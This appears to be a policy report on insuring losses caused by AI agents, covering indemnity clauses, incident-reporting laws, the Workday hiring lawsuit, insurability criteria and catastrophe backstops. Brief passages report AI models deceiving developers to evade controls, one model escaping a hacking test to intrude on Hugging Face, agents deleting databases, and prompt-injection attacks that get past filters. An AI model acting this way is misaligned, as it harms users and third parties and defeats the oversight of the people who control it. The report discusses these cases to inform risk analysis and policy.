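Public agencies may have less freedom to compromise. Alliant tells them not to rewrite their requirements to fit a contractor's existing insurance. But it allows lower limits for very small vendors on small jobs, provided the agency considers how much harm the work could cause as well as the contract's price. It also warns that brokers sometimes say an endorsement is unavailable without having asked the insurer, so a supplier seeking an exception will be more convincing with a written refusal from the insurer.

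Insurance can't solve some mismatches. PLUS (2026), an association for professional liability insurance, describes US court decisions that stopped defendants in housing discrimination cases from passing their whole loss on to a contractor, although some courts let them recover a share. If courts treated hiring claims the same way, an employer might be unable to enforce its software supplier's promise to pay for all such losses. In that case, the supplier's liability policy would have no debt to cover.

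The worst choice is to sign the clause without the required insurance. The supplier would be in breach from the first day and would have to pay any loss itself. The customer might not notice at first, because in-house lawyers told Loeb & Loeb that companies often lack a clear process for checking whether AI vendors keep their promises. But the customer would almost certainly ask for the policy after a loss.

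## Do companies using AI face the legal pressure that drove cyber insurance?

People can already sue over harm from AI, but AI does not seem to have a close equivalent of the breach notification laws that helped create demand for cyber insurance. A company whose AI system makes a costly mistake often has no duty to tell the people it harmed.

Suppose the scheduling company's hiring tool ranks older applicants lower. The applicants get an ordinary rejection or hear nothing, and may never learn that software was involved. If an AI agent instead emails the patient database to a stranger, the breach laws probably apply, because they depend on who acquired the data, not how it got out. But the company would claim the costs on its cyber policy first, so these laws create more demand for cyber insurance than for AI insurance.

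Notification laws also gave insurers data about breaches. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that most early cyber policies covered data breaches because at least some public data existed on them. Organizations did not have to report most ransomware or denial-of-service attacks, and many chose not to disclose them. Schwarcz and Wolff expect many AI incidents to stay hidden for the same reason. In some cases even the victim will not know that AI was involved, for example when a criminal uses it to write malware.

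### What California's SB 53 requires

California has a reporting law for AI, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. Its reporting duties began on January 1, 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. They apply to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant for the most advanced models. A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

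- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's internal parameters without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes, such as a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight that causes more than $1 billion in damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

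The scheduling company has no duties under SB 53 because it uses a model that someone else trained. Its model provider would not have to report the $80,000 payment either, since the threshold for property damage is $1 billion.

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law does not require the developer to tell the victims, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without names. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty for failing to report. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

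An incident in July 2026 shows how little this helps a victim. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed on July 16 that an intruder had spent days inside its systems. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was one of its models, which had escaped from a test of its hacking ability. It is unclear whether SB 53 required a report, since nobody was hurt and the model was undergoing a test. Any report would have gone to the state, not to Hugging Face. According to CSIS, Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI at the time, and OpenAI had not agreed to its request for a full log of the agents' actions.

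Other reporting rules may give insurers more data without doing much for victims. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. CSIS wants the federal government to build a database of ordinary AI incidents, modeled on the system through which pilots report near misses. Companies would report voluntarily in return for confidentiality and some legal protection. For severe incidents, CSIS suggests compulsory reports that people suing the company could not obtain. An insurer could use the database to estimate how often agents misdirect payments, but victims would not get a letter telling them they had a claim.

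### Who may have to pay when an agent causes harm

If the scheduling company sells the hospital group an agent that pays the wrong firms, the group can sue for breach of contract, up to the liability cap. A patient who has no contract with the company needs another kind of claim. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, describe three that are likely to matter for agents in the US:

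- **Negligence** is a failure to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable physical injury.
- **Product liability** makes a commercial seller pay for injuries from a product whose design, manufacture or instructions are defective, even if the seller was careful.
- **Vicarious liability** makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. Courts could plausibly extend it to AI agents.

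Suppose the agent cancels an urgent appointment and the patient's condition worsens. In a negligence claim, the patient would have to show that a careful company would have tested or supervised the agent better. In a product liability claim, the patient would have to identify a defect and might also have to persuade the court that the software is a product, not a service. Vicarious liability could be easier for the patient, who would not have to prove that the company itself was careless but would still have to prove that the agent did something that would have been wrongful if an employee had done it.

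All three suit claims for physical injury better than claims for lost money. US courts often reject negligence and product liability claims for purely financial losses, so a customer that loses money because of its supplier's AI agent will usually have to rely on the contract. The customer therefore has to negotiate for an indemnity and insurance before anything goes wrong.

### The case against Workday

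*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a supplier of AI tools can be liable to people who are not its customers. Workday sells software that employers use to sort job applications. Rejected applicants allege that its AI tools disproportionately screened out people because of race, age and disability. The court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, a party that acts on another's behalf. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), this could significantly expand the liability of companies that sell AI hiring tools.

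A June 2026 ruling favored the plaintiffs on most points. According to lawyers in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the court held that under California law an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. The court rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customer was. It also let applicants from other states bring claims under California law, because they alleged that the screening decisions came from Workday's operations there.

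In July the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a separate ruling on federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. That ruling let job applicants claim "disparate impact", meaning that a practice harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. Workday may still win this point later. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants cannot bring such claims under the age discrimination law.

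More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to stop them from suing as a group and to reject proposed classes that could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that for most of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI features scored or ranked them. It also says applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. The court will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

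Workday's argument shows how the lack of a notification law hurts AI victims, since a rejected applicant cannot tell from the rejection whether software was responsible. In May 2025, about two years after the lawsuit was filed in 2023, the court partly made up for this by allowing the plaintiffs to notify other applicants and invite them to join.

CSIS describes Workday as a company that deploys AI, but in this case its role is closer to that of the scheduling company, which is a supplier. A win for the plaintiffs would give suppliers of hiring tools a stronger reason to buy insurance. Employers would still have reason to worry about their own liability, and Duane Morris advises them to review their suppliers' indemnities and their own rights to audit the tools.

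Federal agencies are putting less pressure on these companies than before. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley earlier in the case. But Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using the disparate impact theory in their enforcement. The order did not end Mobley's private lawsuit.

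### How many lawsuits there are

CSIS cites three counts, which measure different things:

| Source | What it counts | 2025 figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testudo | US lawsuits involving generative AI, cumulative | Not given | 978% since 2021 |
| Wolfe Research | Consumer lawsuits related to AI against US businesses | About 800 | 140% in a year |
| Stanford AI Index | AI incidents, whether or not anyone sued | 362 | 55% in a year |

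Testudo's percentage is hard to interpret without the number of lawsuits. An increase from 10 lawsuits to 108 would also be about 978%, and a cumulative total can never fall. Testudo sells insurance against these lawsuits, so it benefits if they seem alarming.

The Wolfe estimate is more useful because it implies a number for one year, about 330 lawsuits in 2024. For comparison, US-based insurers closed almost 10,000 cyber claims with payment that year, although many cyber claims involve no lawsuit. AI litigation is growing quickly but probably still produces far fewer claims than cyber incidents.

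None of the three counts shows how many defendants use AI without developing it. Some of the best-known cases are against developers, including copyright lawsuits against OpenAI and a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. A copyright lawsuit over how OpenAI trained its models gives the scheduling company little reason to insure its payment agent.

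### Europe's two liability directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 but formally withdrew it in July 2025. The directive would have helped victims get evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. These measures would have addressed part of the problem that the applicants in *Mobley* face.

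The EU's revised Product Liability Directive became law in 2024 and treats software, including AI, as a product. As adopted, it applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for losses from injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data they do not use professionally. A hospital could not use it to recover a misdirected payment, although a patient could use it if defective scheduling software caused an injury.

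The revised directive may therefore increase demand for insurance among companies whose AI could injure people, but it gives business customers no new claims. Its effect on injury claims is also uncertain. CSIS says the 1985 directive produced few cases, and the Italian law professor Andrea Bertolini says the revision keeps its main limitations. In the UK, AI systems mostly do not count as products, so an injured person usually has to prove negligence. CSIS concludes that in Europe, as in the US, contracts largely determine who pays for losses from AI.

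### Would stricter liability increase useful insurance?

It can be very hard to prove why an AI system made a decision. Many legal scholars therefore favor strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its AI causes even if nobody can show that the company was careless or the product was defective. Strict liability would give companies more to insure against.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that covering injuries through companies' liability insurance could hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Many victims already have health insurance that covers their injuries. If the company's liability insurance also covers those injuries, customers pay for both policies, through their health premiums and through higher prices.

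Suppose an AI product causes 100 injuries a year, each with $10,000 in medical bills that health insurance pays. Strict liability adds another $1 million in compensation. If lawyers and administration cost $500,000, customers as a group have to pay $1.5 million more for the product to receive $1 million for bills that insurance had already covered. They benefit only if strict liability prevents harm worth more than the extra $500,000.

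This example leaves out pain and lost wages, which health insurance does not cover. The duplication is also smaller when a health insurer can recover its costs from the company responsible. Geistfeld's argument is weaker for the losses that agents are most likely to cause businesses, because a hospital group that loses $80,000 or an applicant who loses a job opportunity probably has no insurance that would cover the loss.

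Weil and colleagues emphasize the opposite problem, which is that weak liability rules give companies little reason to buy liability insurance. Even a large policy pays victims nothing if the company isn't liable to them. They recommend strict liability for only some AI harms, which could be compatible with Geistfeld's argument if lawmakers chose harms for which victims rarely have their own insurance.

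### Proposals to require or encourage insurance

Lawmakers could also create demand by making insurance compulsory, as nearly every US state does for drivers. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes this for developers of frontier models. The government would set a minimum level of cover, and insurers would judge how safe each developer was. Weil argues that developers will not buy enough voluntarily, because a company that could never pay for a huge disaster has little reason to insure against one. The proposal would not directly require the scheduling company to buy insurance. It also would not cover the most extreme losses, for which Weil suggests other measures, including government backstops.

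A competing idea is to license private organizations to check whether AI systems meet safety goals set by the government. Connecticut has enacted a pilot. Its consumer protection department can approve up to five such organizations, according to a bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). CSIS reports that the voluntary pilot begins on July 1, 2027, and that a company can use its verification as evidence if someone sues it. CSIS recommends licensed verifiers, but its research received funding from Fathom, the nonprofit that developed and promotes the idea.

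Verification might make insurance easier to buy, because insurers could use the results to assess applicants. It could also reduce the need for insurance. A bill in Ohio would create a presumption that a verified company is not liable for the kinds of harm its verification covers. A victim would need clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct to overcome it, and if few victims could do so, the company would have less reason to buy liability cover. Weil objects mainly that AI companies would usually choose and pay their own verifiers, a conflict of interest that critics also see in AIUC-1. An insurer, by contrast, would lose money if it approved an unsafe developer.

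China is trying to increase the supply of science and technology insurance. In March 2026, four government bodies published 20 measures on it, including a call for dedicated products for AI and other fields (Trivium China, 2026). Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to boost high-quality development of sci-tech insurance* (2026) reports that the guidelines also encourage insurers to offer small technology companies simpler and cheaper policies, but it mentions no requirement to buy them. Premiums for science and technology insurance rose 44% in 2025, before the guidelines appeared. That figure covers the whole sector, so it does not show how much Chinese companies spend on AI insurance.

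The table shows which of these measures are law. The FRONTIER Act is a US bill that would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers.

| Measure | Status | Would anyone have to buy insurance? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | No |
| Connecticut's verifier pilot | Law, starting in July 2027 | No |
| Ohio's verifier bill | In committee in August 2026 | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Not law | No |
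| Weil's compulsory insurance | Proposal | Yes, frontier developers |
| China's guidelines | Government policy | No requirement reported |

Cyber insurance became a common contract term even though no general law required companies to buy it. Notification laws such as SB 1386 did not require insurance, and public bodies required it only from companies that wanted their business.

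## Can insurers price losses caused by AI agents?

An insurer prices a policy by estimating how often a loss will happen and what it will cost. It then adds its expenses, a profit and a margin for bad years. Suppose the scheduling company's payment agent handles 50,000 invoices a year and pays one in 10,000 to the wrong firm. If the average invoice is $2,000 and the company recovers half the money, it will lose about $5,000 a year. At an error rate of one in 1,000, it will lose $50,000. An insurer that doesn't know which rate is right could charge ten times too much, or a tenth of what it needs.

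### The nine tests of insurability

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, set out in 1982. Jia and colleagues applied them to generative AI in their October 2025 report for the Geneva Association.

| Criterion | What insurers want | Problem with generative AI | Outright failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses occur by chance, at a rate insurers can estimate | Failures are hard to predict if nobody has tested the system thoroughly | No |
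| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could afford the worst case | One fault could disrupt many companies | Yes |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate | Fines and misinformation could be expensive | Yes |
| Loss frequency | There are enough similar losses to estimate a rate | Data are scarce and uses vary widely | No |
| Information asymmetry | The insurer knows nearly as much as the buyer | Insurers struggle to check systems and controls | Yes |
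| Adequate premiums | The price covers costs and buyers can afford it | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small companies | No |
| Acceptable limits | Buyers can get enough cover | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | No |
| Public policy | Cover is consistent with society's values | AI can produce harmful or biased content | No |
| Legal permissibility | Cover complies with the law | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing | No |

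CSIS names loss frequency as an outright failure in one part of its paper and average loss in another. The Geneva Association's own summary names average loss. All three failures concern the insurer's ability to estimate and bear losses, rather than legal or moral objections to the insurance.

Jia and colleagues call their ratings "inherently subjective", and the ratings cover generative AI as a whole, including deepfakes and copyright disputes. They consider older AI systems easier to insure because these do narrow tasks within defined limits. An agent that can only pay approved invoices of up to $5,000 may be more like those systems, even if it runs on a language model.

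The conclusion about average loss probably applies least to such an agent. It rests on examples such as misinformation campaigns and regulatory fines, which cause much larger losses than most mistakes a small company's agent could make. The NetDiligence data showed that very few cyber claims from smaller companies reach $5 million. There are no comparable figures for agents, but a few famous cases are a poor guide to the typical loss.

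The conclusion about information asymmetry is more convincing. In the same survey of 600 buyers, companies that used generative AI more often, or had already suffered severe failures, showed more demand for insurance. If insurers cannot identify these companies, they risk adverse selection. Suppose half of applicants each cost an insurer $5,000 a year in claims and the other half each cost $15,000. A uniform price of $10,000 covers the average, but if the lower-cost half decides it is too expensive, the insurer loses $5,000 a year on each remaining policy.

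Leung and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion by rating specific risks separately. Hallucination and model drift, in which a model loses accuracy as the world changes, meet all six of their criteria, which condense Berliner's list. Bias is insurable if companies have controls against it. The failure of a model that many companies use rates poorly because the losses are neither independent nor bounded, and affordable cover is not feasible.

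Several insurers already quote prices for hallucination losses, which is part of the case that insurers can price them. But an insurer may be willing to sell coverage before it has measured the risk. AIG's first prices for cyber insurance, for example, were largely guesswork.

Some losses from agents are also less random than they look. An agent is open to data theft by prompt injection if it can read private data, receives untrusted content and can communicate with outsiders, a combination the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Leung and colleagues put the accuracy of filters at about 95% on known attack patterns. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. An insurer would do better to require the company to remove one of the three abilities than to try to predict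 how often someone will attack.

### Why the known losses have no useful average

CSIS illustrates the pricing problem with four cases, whose amounts range from 812 Canadian dollars to $1.5 billion.

| Case | Amount | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | CAD 812 | A chatbot gave a customer wrong refund advice | Tribunal award |
| Arup | $25 million | Criminals used deepfakes to deceive an employee | Stolen |
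| Google | $110 million | AI search summaries allegedly defamed a company | Claimed in a lawsuit |
| Anthropic | $1.5 billion | Authors sued over the copying of their books | Settlement |

The Anthropic settlement is about 2.5 million times as large as the Air Canada award. Of the four cases CSIS discusses, only Air Canada and Google involve a system that confidently generates false content. At Arup, the AI did what the criminals wanted, and the authors' complaint against Anthropic was about how the company had obtained and used their books. CSIS nonetheless attributes all four cases to confidently generated false content and concludes that any premium is a guess.

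The four amounts average about $409 million, which is useless for pricing any policy. An underwriter would group the cases separately and ask different questions about each. The main question would be how employees confirm payments at Arup, and whether a developer like Anthropic has the right to use its training data. Neither has much to do with the scheduling company's chance of losing $80,000 through its payment agent.

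None of the four losses came from an agent's own action. Agents have caused other incidents, such as the deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS, but nobody has published the figures an insurer needs. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* cites a May 2026 count by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, of 44 misalignment incidents involving agents from all the major developers. To turn that count into a rate, an insurer would need to know how many agents were in use. It would also need to know what each incident cost, and some may have cost nothing.

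Tests can measure how frequently AI agents misbehave, but often in situations unlike those an insurer would cover. CSIS reports that the UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs with OpenAI and Anthropic models, or about 8%. An insurer can't assume from this that 8% of agents processing invoices will do something similar at work.

### How quickly claims data goes out of date

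Even a simple claim rate takes a lot of data to measure. Suppose 1% of insured companies make a claim each year. An insurer with 1,000 policies expects ten claims, but could plausibly see five or sixteen by chance. To measure the rate to within 10% of its true value with 95% confidence, it needs about 380 claims. Collecting that many takes 38 years with 1,000 policies and almost four years with 10,000. Even after four years, few of the agents will still use the models they started with.

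Insured losses can rise even as models improve. If a new model makes half as many mistakes, and a company therefore trusts it with payments ten times as large, the expected loss rises fivefold. Trout and colleagues say something like this is already happening, because agents' capabilities appear to be growing faster than their reliability, which makes incidents more severe. They conclude that insurability is "trending the wrong way". The warning is more credible because AIUC sells insurance for this risk and might be expected to give a rosier view of it.

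In the Geneva Association's report, Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine adds that insurers struggle to decide when to assess a model that keeps changing. A general-purpose model can respond to so many kinds of request that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Insurers can often assess cyber risk from public data, but most AI systems operate inside companies.

Many insurers have not started collecting the data they could get. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025 and found that most of their answers were "informed by views and opinions rather than data". Underwriters gathered little information about how their customers used AI. An insurer could begin by asking on every application which tasks the applicant's agents perform and the largest payment they can make without approval.

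Cyber data goes out of date too. According to a Gallagher Re analysis that CSIS cites, the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. Insurers can still sell cyber policies because most last only a year. If the price is wrong, the insurer can change it at renewal, although it may have lost a lot of money by then.

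Testing can replace some of the missing claims data. Frank Schmid of the reinsurer Gen Re suggests evaluating how well an AI application performs, even if nobody understands the model's inner workings. An insurer could run 10,000 sample invoices through the scheduling company's agent after every major update. If the agent made one error, the estimated error rate would be one in 10,000, though the true rate could be more than five times higher. The test also would not show how much the company could recover from a firm it had paid by mistake.

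### What a shared model failure does to an insurer

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, a large number of them are very unlikely to happen in the same year, so even a 1-in-1,000 bad year would cost about $21 million.

Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and 0.1 percentage points of each company's 1% risk come from a failure of that model. The other 0.9 points come from separate mistakes, which cost the insurer an average of $9 million a year. The shared failure has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would cost $1 billion, which adds an average of $1 million a year.

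| | Independent losses only | With a shared model failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of loss per company | 1% | 1% |
| Expected claims per year | $10 million | About $10 million |
| Cost of a one-in-1,000 year | About $21 million | $1 billion |

The insurer could charge the same premium in both cases and break even in the long run, but with the shared failure it might become insolvent first. If it collects $15,000 per policy, or $15 million in total, the amount it needs beyond that to pay claims in a one-in-1,000 year is $6 million when losses are independent and $985 million with the shared failure.

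If investors require 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the extra capital costs about $480 per policy in the first case and $78,800 in the second. The second figure is almost eight times the expected claims on the policy. Few companies would pay that much, so an insurer is more likely to restrict the cover than to charge the full price.

The insurer's own claims would probably not reveal the problem. A shared failure with a 0.1% yearly chance has a 99% chance of not happening in ten years. Until it happens, the insurer sees an average of nine claims a year instead of ten, which is easily mistaken for normal variation. The insurer therefore has to estimate the risk by finding out which models its customers use and imagining how those models might fail.

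The answer depends heavily on what the insurer assumes about the failure. A failure might affect only the 30% of customers that use a particular version of the model, and cost them an average of $200,000 each. The insurer would then pay $60 million, a serious loss but a small fraction of $1 billion. Whether the policies are a reasonable business or a threat to the insurer's survival can depend on the share of customers affected and their average loss, and nobody has measured either.

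### Is this worse than in cyber insurance?

CSIS says that a defect in an AI model could harm thousands of companies at once, whereas a breach at one company does not automatically spread to every other company with the same software. This contrast understates how much risk companies already share. The NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, and in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers in many countries. CSIS itself uses the CrowdStrike outage to illustrate the pattern it fears from AI.

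The CrowdStrike software was a form of endpoint detection and response, which cyber insurers had been requiring for several years. It made each customer safer from ransomware, but it also gave many of them the same point of failure. Standards for AI agents could have a similar effect if they led most companies to use the same monitoring product.

Pain wrote a few months after the outage that losses from the best-known shared cyber incidents had still been manageable for insurers. Some of these incidents caused less than $250 million in insured losses, the level at which Verisk's claims service counts an event as a cyber catastrophe. A failure can affect many companies without ruining insurers, because some companies recover quickly and many have no cover.

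AI failures could still be worse than computer crashes in some ways. People notice a crash immediately, but a model that starts misreading one type of invoice might send out wrong payments for weeks. Companies may also use the same model in hiring, medicine and customer service, so one defect could lead to claims under several kinds of insurance. An insurer that sells few AI policies might then pay most of the resulting claims under its older policies.

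But companies give the same model different instructions, tools and limits. A fault in how the model reads dates might cancel appointments at the scheduling company and do no harm at a design studio. Jia and colleagues worry that AI's uses are too varied for insurers to pool the risks, and also that its losses are too correlated. Both concerns are reasonable, but they partly offset each other, because the variety that makes ordinary claims harder to predict also makes one fault less likely to cost every customer the same amount.

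Shared model failure seems like a version of the problem cyber insurers already face, with possible losses that are even harder to estimate, although Leung and colleagues call it novel. But they are right that individual policies do not solve it. None of the 26 products and exclusions they studied covers an insurer against losses that accumulate across its customers.

### How much cover is available

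The largest known buyer of AI cover is a developer, OpenAI. It had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with help from Aon, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report summarized by Insurance Journal. Another person said the figure was much lower, but all the sources agreed that it was far too little for the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might face. Even $300 million would have covered just a fifth of Anthropic's settlement. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the newspaper that the market lacks "enough capacity" for model providers, PYMNTS reported.

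That amount is not unusually small for a new kind of insurance. Large companies could assemble $300 million to $350 million of cyber cover just before the Target breach, 16 years after AIG's first cyber policy. But the claims against AI developers are already unusually large. Developers also have money besides insurance to pay them. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) noted that OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors.

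The scheduling company wants only $5 million of cover, much less than the limits of up to $25 million or $50 million per customer already available in separate AI policies. Any large insurer could pay a single $5 million claim. But 10,000 such policies would have combined limits of $50 billion, more than five times total US cyber insurance premiums in 2025. The insurer therefore has to consider what it would owe if many of those customers claimed at the same time.

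Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030. They say this would require industry-wide coordination on incident data, catastrophe models, standards and other parts of the business. No insurer yet appears to offer limits close to that.

### Limiting and spreading the largest losses

Insurers can reduce what they would pay for a shared failure, but someone else then has to bear the rest of the loss. The table shows several methods, each applied separately to the $1 billion failure in the earlier example.

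| Method | Insurer pays | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of $250,000 per policy | $250 million | Policyholders |
| Exclusion for shared model failures | Nothing, if the exclusion holds up in court | Policyholders |
| Reinsurer takes half of every claim | $500 million | The reinsurer |
| Government pays above $100 million | $100 million | Taxpayers, unless the industry repays them |

Low limits and exclusions are the easiest ways for an insurer to limit its losses because it can impose them itself. But they make the policy less valuable to a customer that wants proof its supplier can pay. A hospital group might accept a certificate showing $5 million in coverage without noticing that the policy excludes failures of the model behind the supplier's agent.

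Reinsurance spreads losses further, but cyber insurers already depend on it heavily. Pain estimates that they pass about half their premiums to reinsurers, compared with 10% to 15% in mature lines such as property. Ten reinsurers reportedly provide more than 80% of cyber reinsurance capacity. If the same ten also back AI policies, a single model failure could leave each of them facing claims from many insurers.

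Insurers can also seek money from outside the industry through catastrophe bonds. Investors receive interest on these bonds but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. By December 2024, insurers and reinsurers had issued about $800 million of these bonds for cyber risks, less than the cost of the failure in the example. Investors demanded higher returns than on bonds covering natural disasters, partly because they worried that a large cyberattack might also reduce the value of their other investments. A major AI failure could do the same.

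Some AI developers are considering insuring themselves through captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. OpenAI has discussed funding one with investors' money, according to PYMNTS. A captive can set money aside for claims and buy reinsurance, but any loss that isn't reinsured stays with the company and its investors. It also doesn't help a customer that needs its own insurance.

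CSIS recommends that the government prepare a backstop for the largest losses, and there are precedents. The US created one in 1957 for nuclear accidents and another for terrorism after the September 11 attacks. Britain set up Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombings had driven reinsurers out of the market for terrorism cover in London.

CSIS prefers the model used for nuclear power under the Price-Anderson Act. Each operator has its own cover, and the whole industry contributes to a second layer after an accident, with the government as a backstop if both run out. Trout and colleagues outline a version for AI with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. If the pool held $30 billion and a disaster caused $50 billion of insured losses, the government would have to pay almost $20 billion.

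A backstop needs a clear trigger. A nuclear accident happens at a known plant, but a model failure might appear as thousands of small mistakes at companies that don't know they share a problem. Someone would have to decide whether those mistakes were one event. Merck and its insurers argued for years over whether NotPetya was an act of war, and an unclear definition of an AI catastrophe could lead to similar disputes.

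Fairness is also a concern. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, asks what would justify using public money to underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly provide a public good. Levies on AI companies would partly answer this objection, but only if they covered most of the cost.

### Are fears about insurability exaggerated?

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that concerns about insuring AI liability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies cover some AI liability without mentioning it, and that insurers have begun to sell small amounts of explicit cover. Cyber insurance began the same way and became a large business. They also want courts to consider different kinds of AI liability separately, so that a problem with insuring one kind does not affect the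 rest. The four cases above support that advice, since the size of a copyright settlement is almost no help in estimating the cost of insuring an invoice agent.

CSIS replies that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that companies are adopting AI too quickly to wait until 2046 for AI insurance to do the same. It concedes that CFC, Coalition and AIUC began offering explicit AI cover without federal help, but argues that better incident data and independent checks could speed up the market's development by years. CSIS also says a government backstop would cost nothing if Abraham and Sharkey are right, because it would never pay out. That argument leaves out the possibility that companies would take more risk because they expected the government to pay, a concern Trout and colleagues raise about the US terrorism program.

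Cyber insurance took twenty years to become mainstream, but buyers could get policies much earlier, and premiums reached about $500 million within a decade of AIG's first policy. Even after two decades of claims, insurers could not predict losses well. Loss ratios at the largest cyber insurers rose sharply between 2018 and 2021 because ransomware had changed the typical claim.

The Institute for Law & AI concludes from this history that insurers are unlikely to model AI risks accurately, but a market may not require accurate models. Cyber insurers survived their mistakes because they could raise prices and cut cover at the next renewal, and because low limits had kept many of the resulting losses affordable. AI insurers can do the same with the separate errors of individual agents, so Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about policies with modest limits.

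The history of cyber insurance is less reassuring about failures that hit many customers at once, because an insurer can't correct its prices after a loss that bankrupts it. Nearly 30 years after the first cyber policy, insurers still manage this risk mainly by limiting cover and buying reinsurance from a small group of companies. The scheduling company may therefore be able to buy $5 million of cover for its own agent's mistakes long before it can buy the same cover for a failure of the model that its agent shares with thousands of others.

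## Does requiring insurance make companies or AI agents safer?

An insurer can price a risk well without reducing it. In 2012, US officials hoped that cyber insurers would both price risk well and reduce it. The Department of Homeland Security says it invited 60 participants to a workshop in Washington that October about the obstacles facing cyber insurance. The department wanted the market to grow because it thought insurance could reduce the number of successful attacks. Insurers would base premiums on how well each company protected itself, and companies would improve their security to pay less.

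The department's model was fire insurance. Tom Finan, who worked on the department's inquiry, testified to the U.S. House of Representatives in 2016 that fire insurers had identified specific controls, such as sprinklers, that are now conditions for both insurance and building permits. The department hoped that insurers would find equivalent controls for computer networks, but in Finan's view they were "not there yet".

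Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* why insurers seemed better suited than the government to improve cybersecurity. Their claims records could show which security tools failed, and they could offer discounts for the tools that worked. They could also change their requirements every year, while a single regulation might take many years to pass. The Department of Commerce also expected insurers to know a lot about which practices were effective.

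Insurance reduces losses in this way only if the controls work, insurers get companies to adopt them, and attackers don't do the same damage somewhere else instead. There is reasonable evidence that some controls work, less that insurers get companies to adopt them, and very little that total losses fall as a result.

### Which controls go with fewer claims

The most detailed public figures come from *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023 by Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the broker Marsh. Analysts matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each security control, they divided the share of companies without it that had an incident by the corresponding share for companies with it. If 10% of companies without a control had an incident, compared with 5% of those with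 it, the ratio would be 2.

| Control | Ratio | Share of companies with it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% |
| Limits on administrator rights on employees' computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced endpoint security | 2.23 | 82% |
| Fixing high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% |
| Fixing critical flaws within a week | 1.57 | 53% |

Insurers had mostly stressed endpoint detection, multi-factor authentication and limits on administrators' accounts, so the result for hardening was a surprise. Marsh McLennan called its analysis an industry first and said companies had previously relied on expert opinion to choose controls. If the analysis was the first of its kind, the industry took more than a decade after the workshop to publish the kind of comparison that officials had expected insurers to make.

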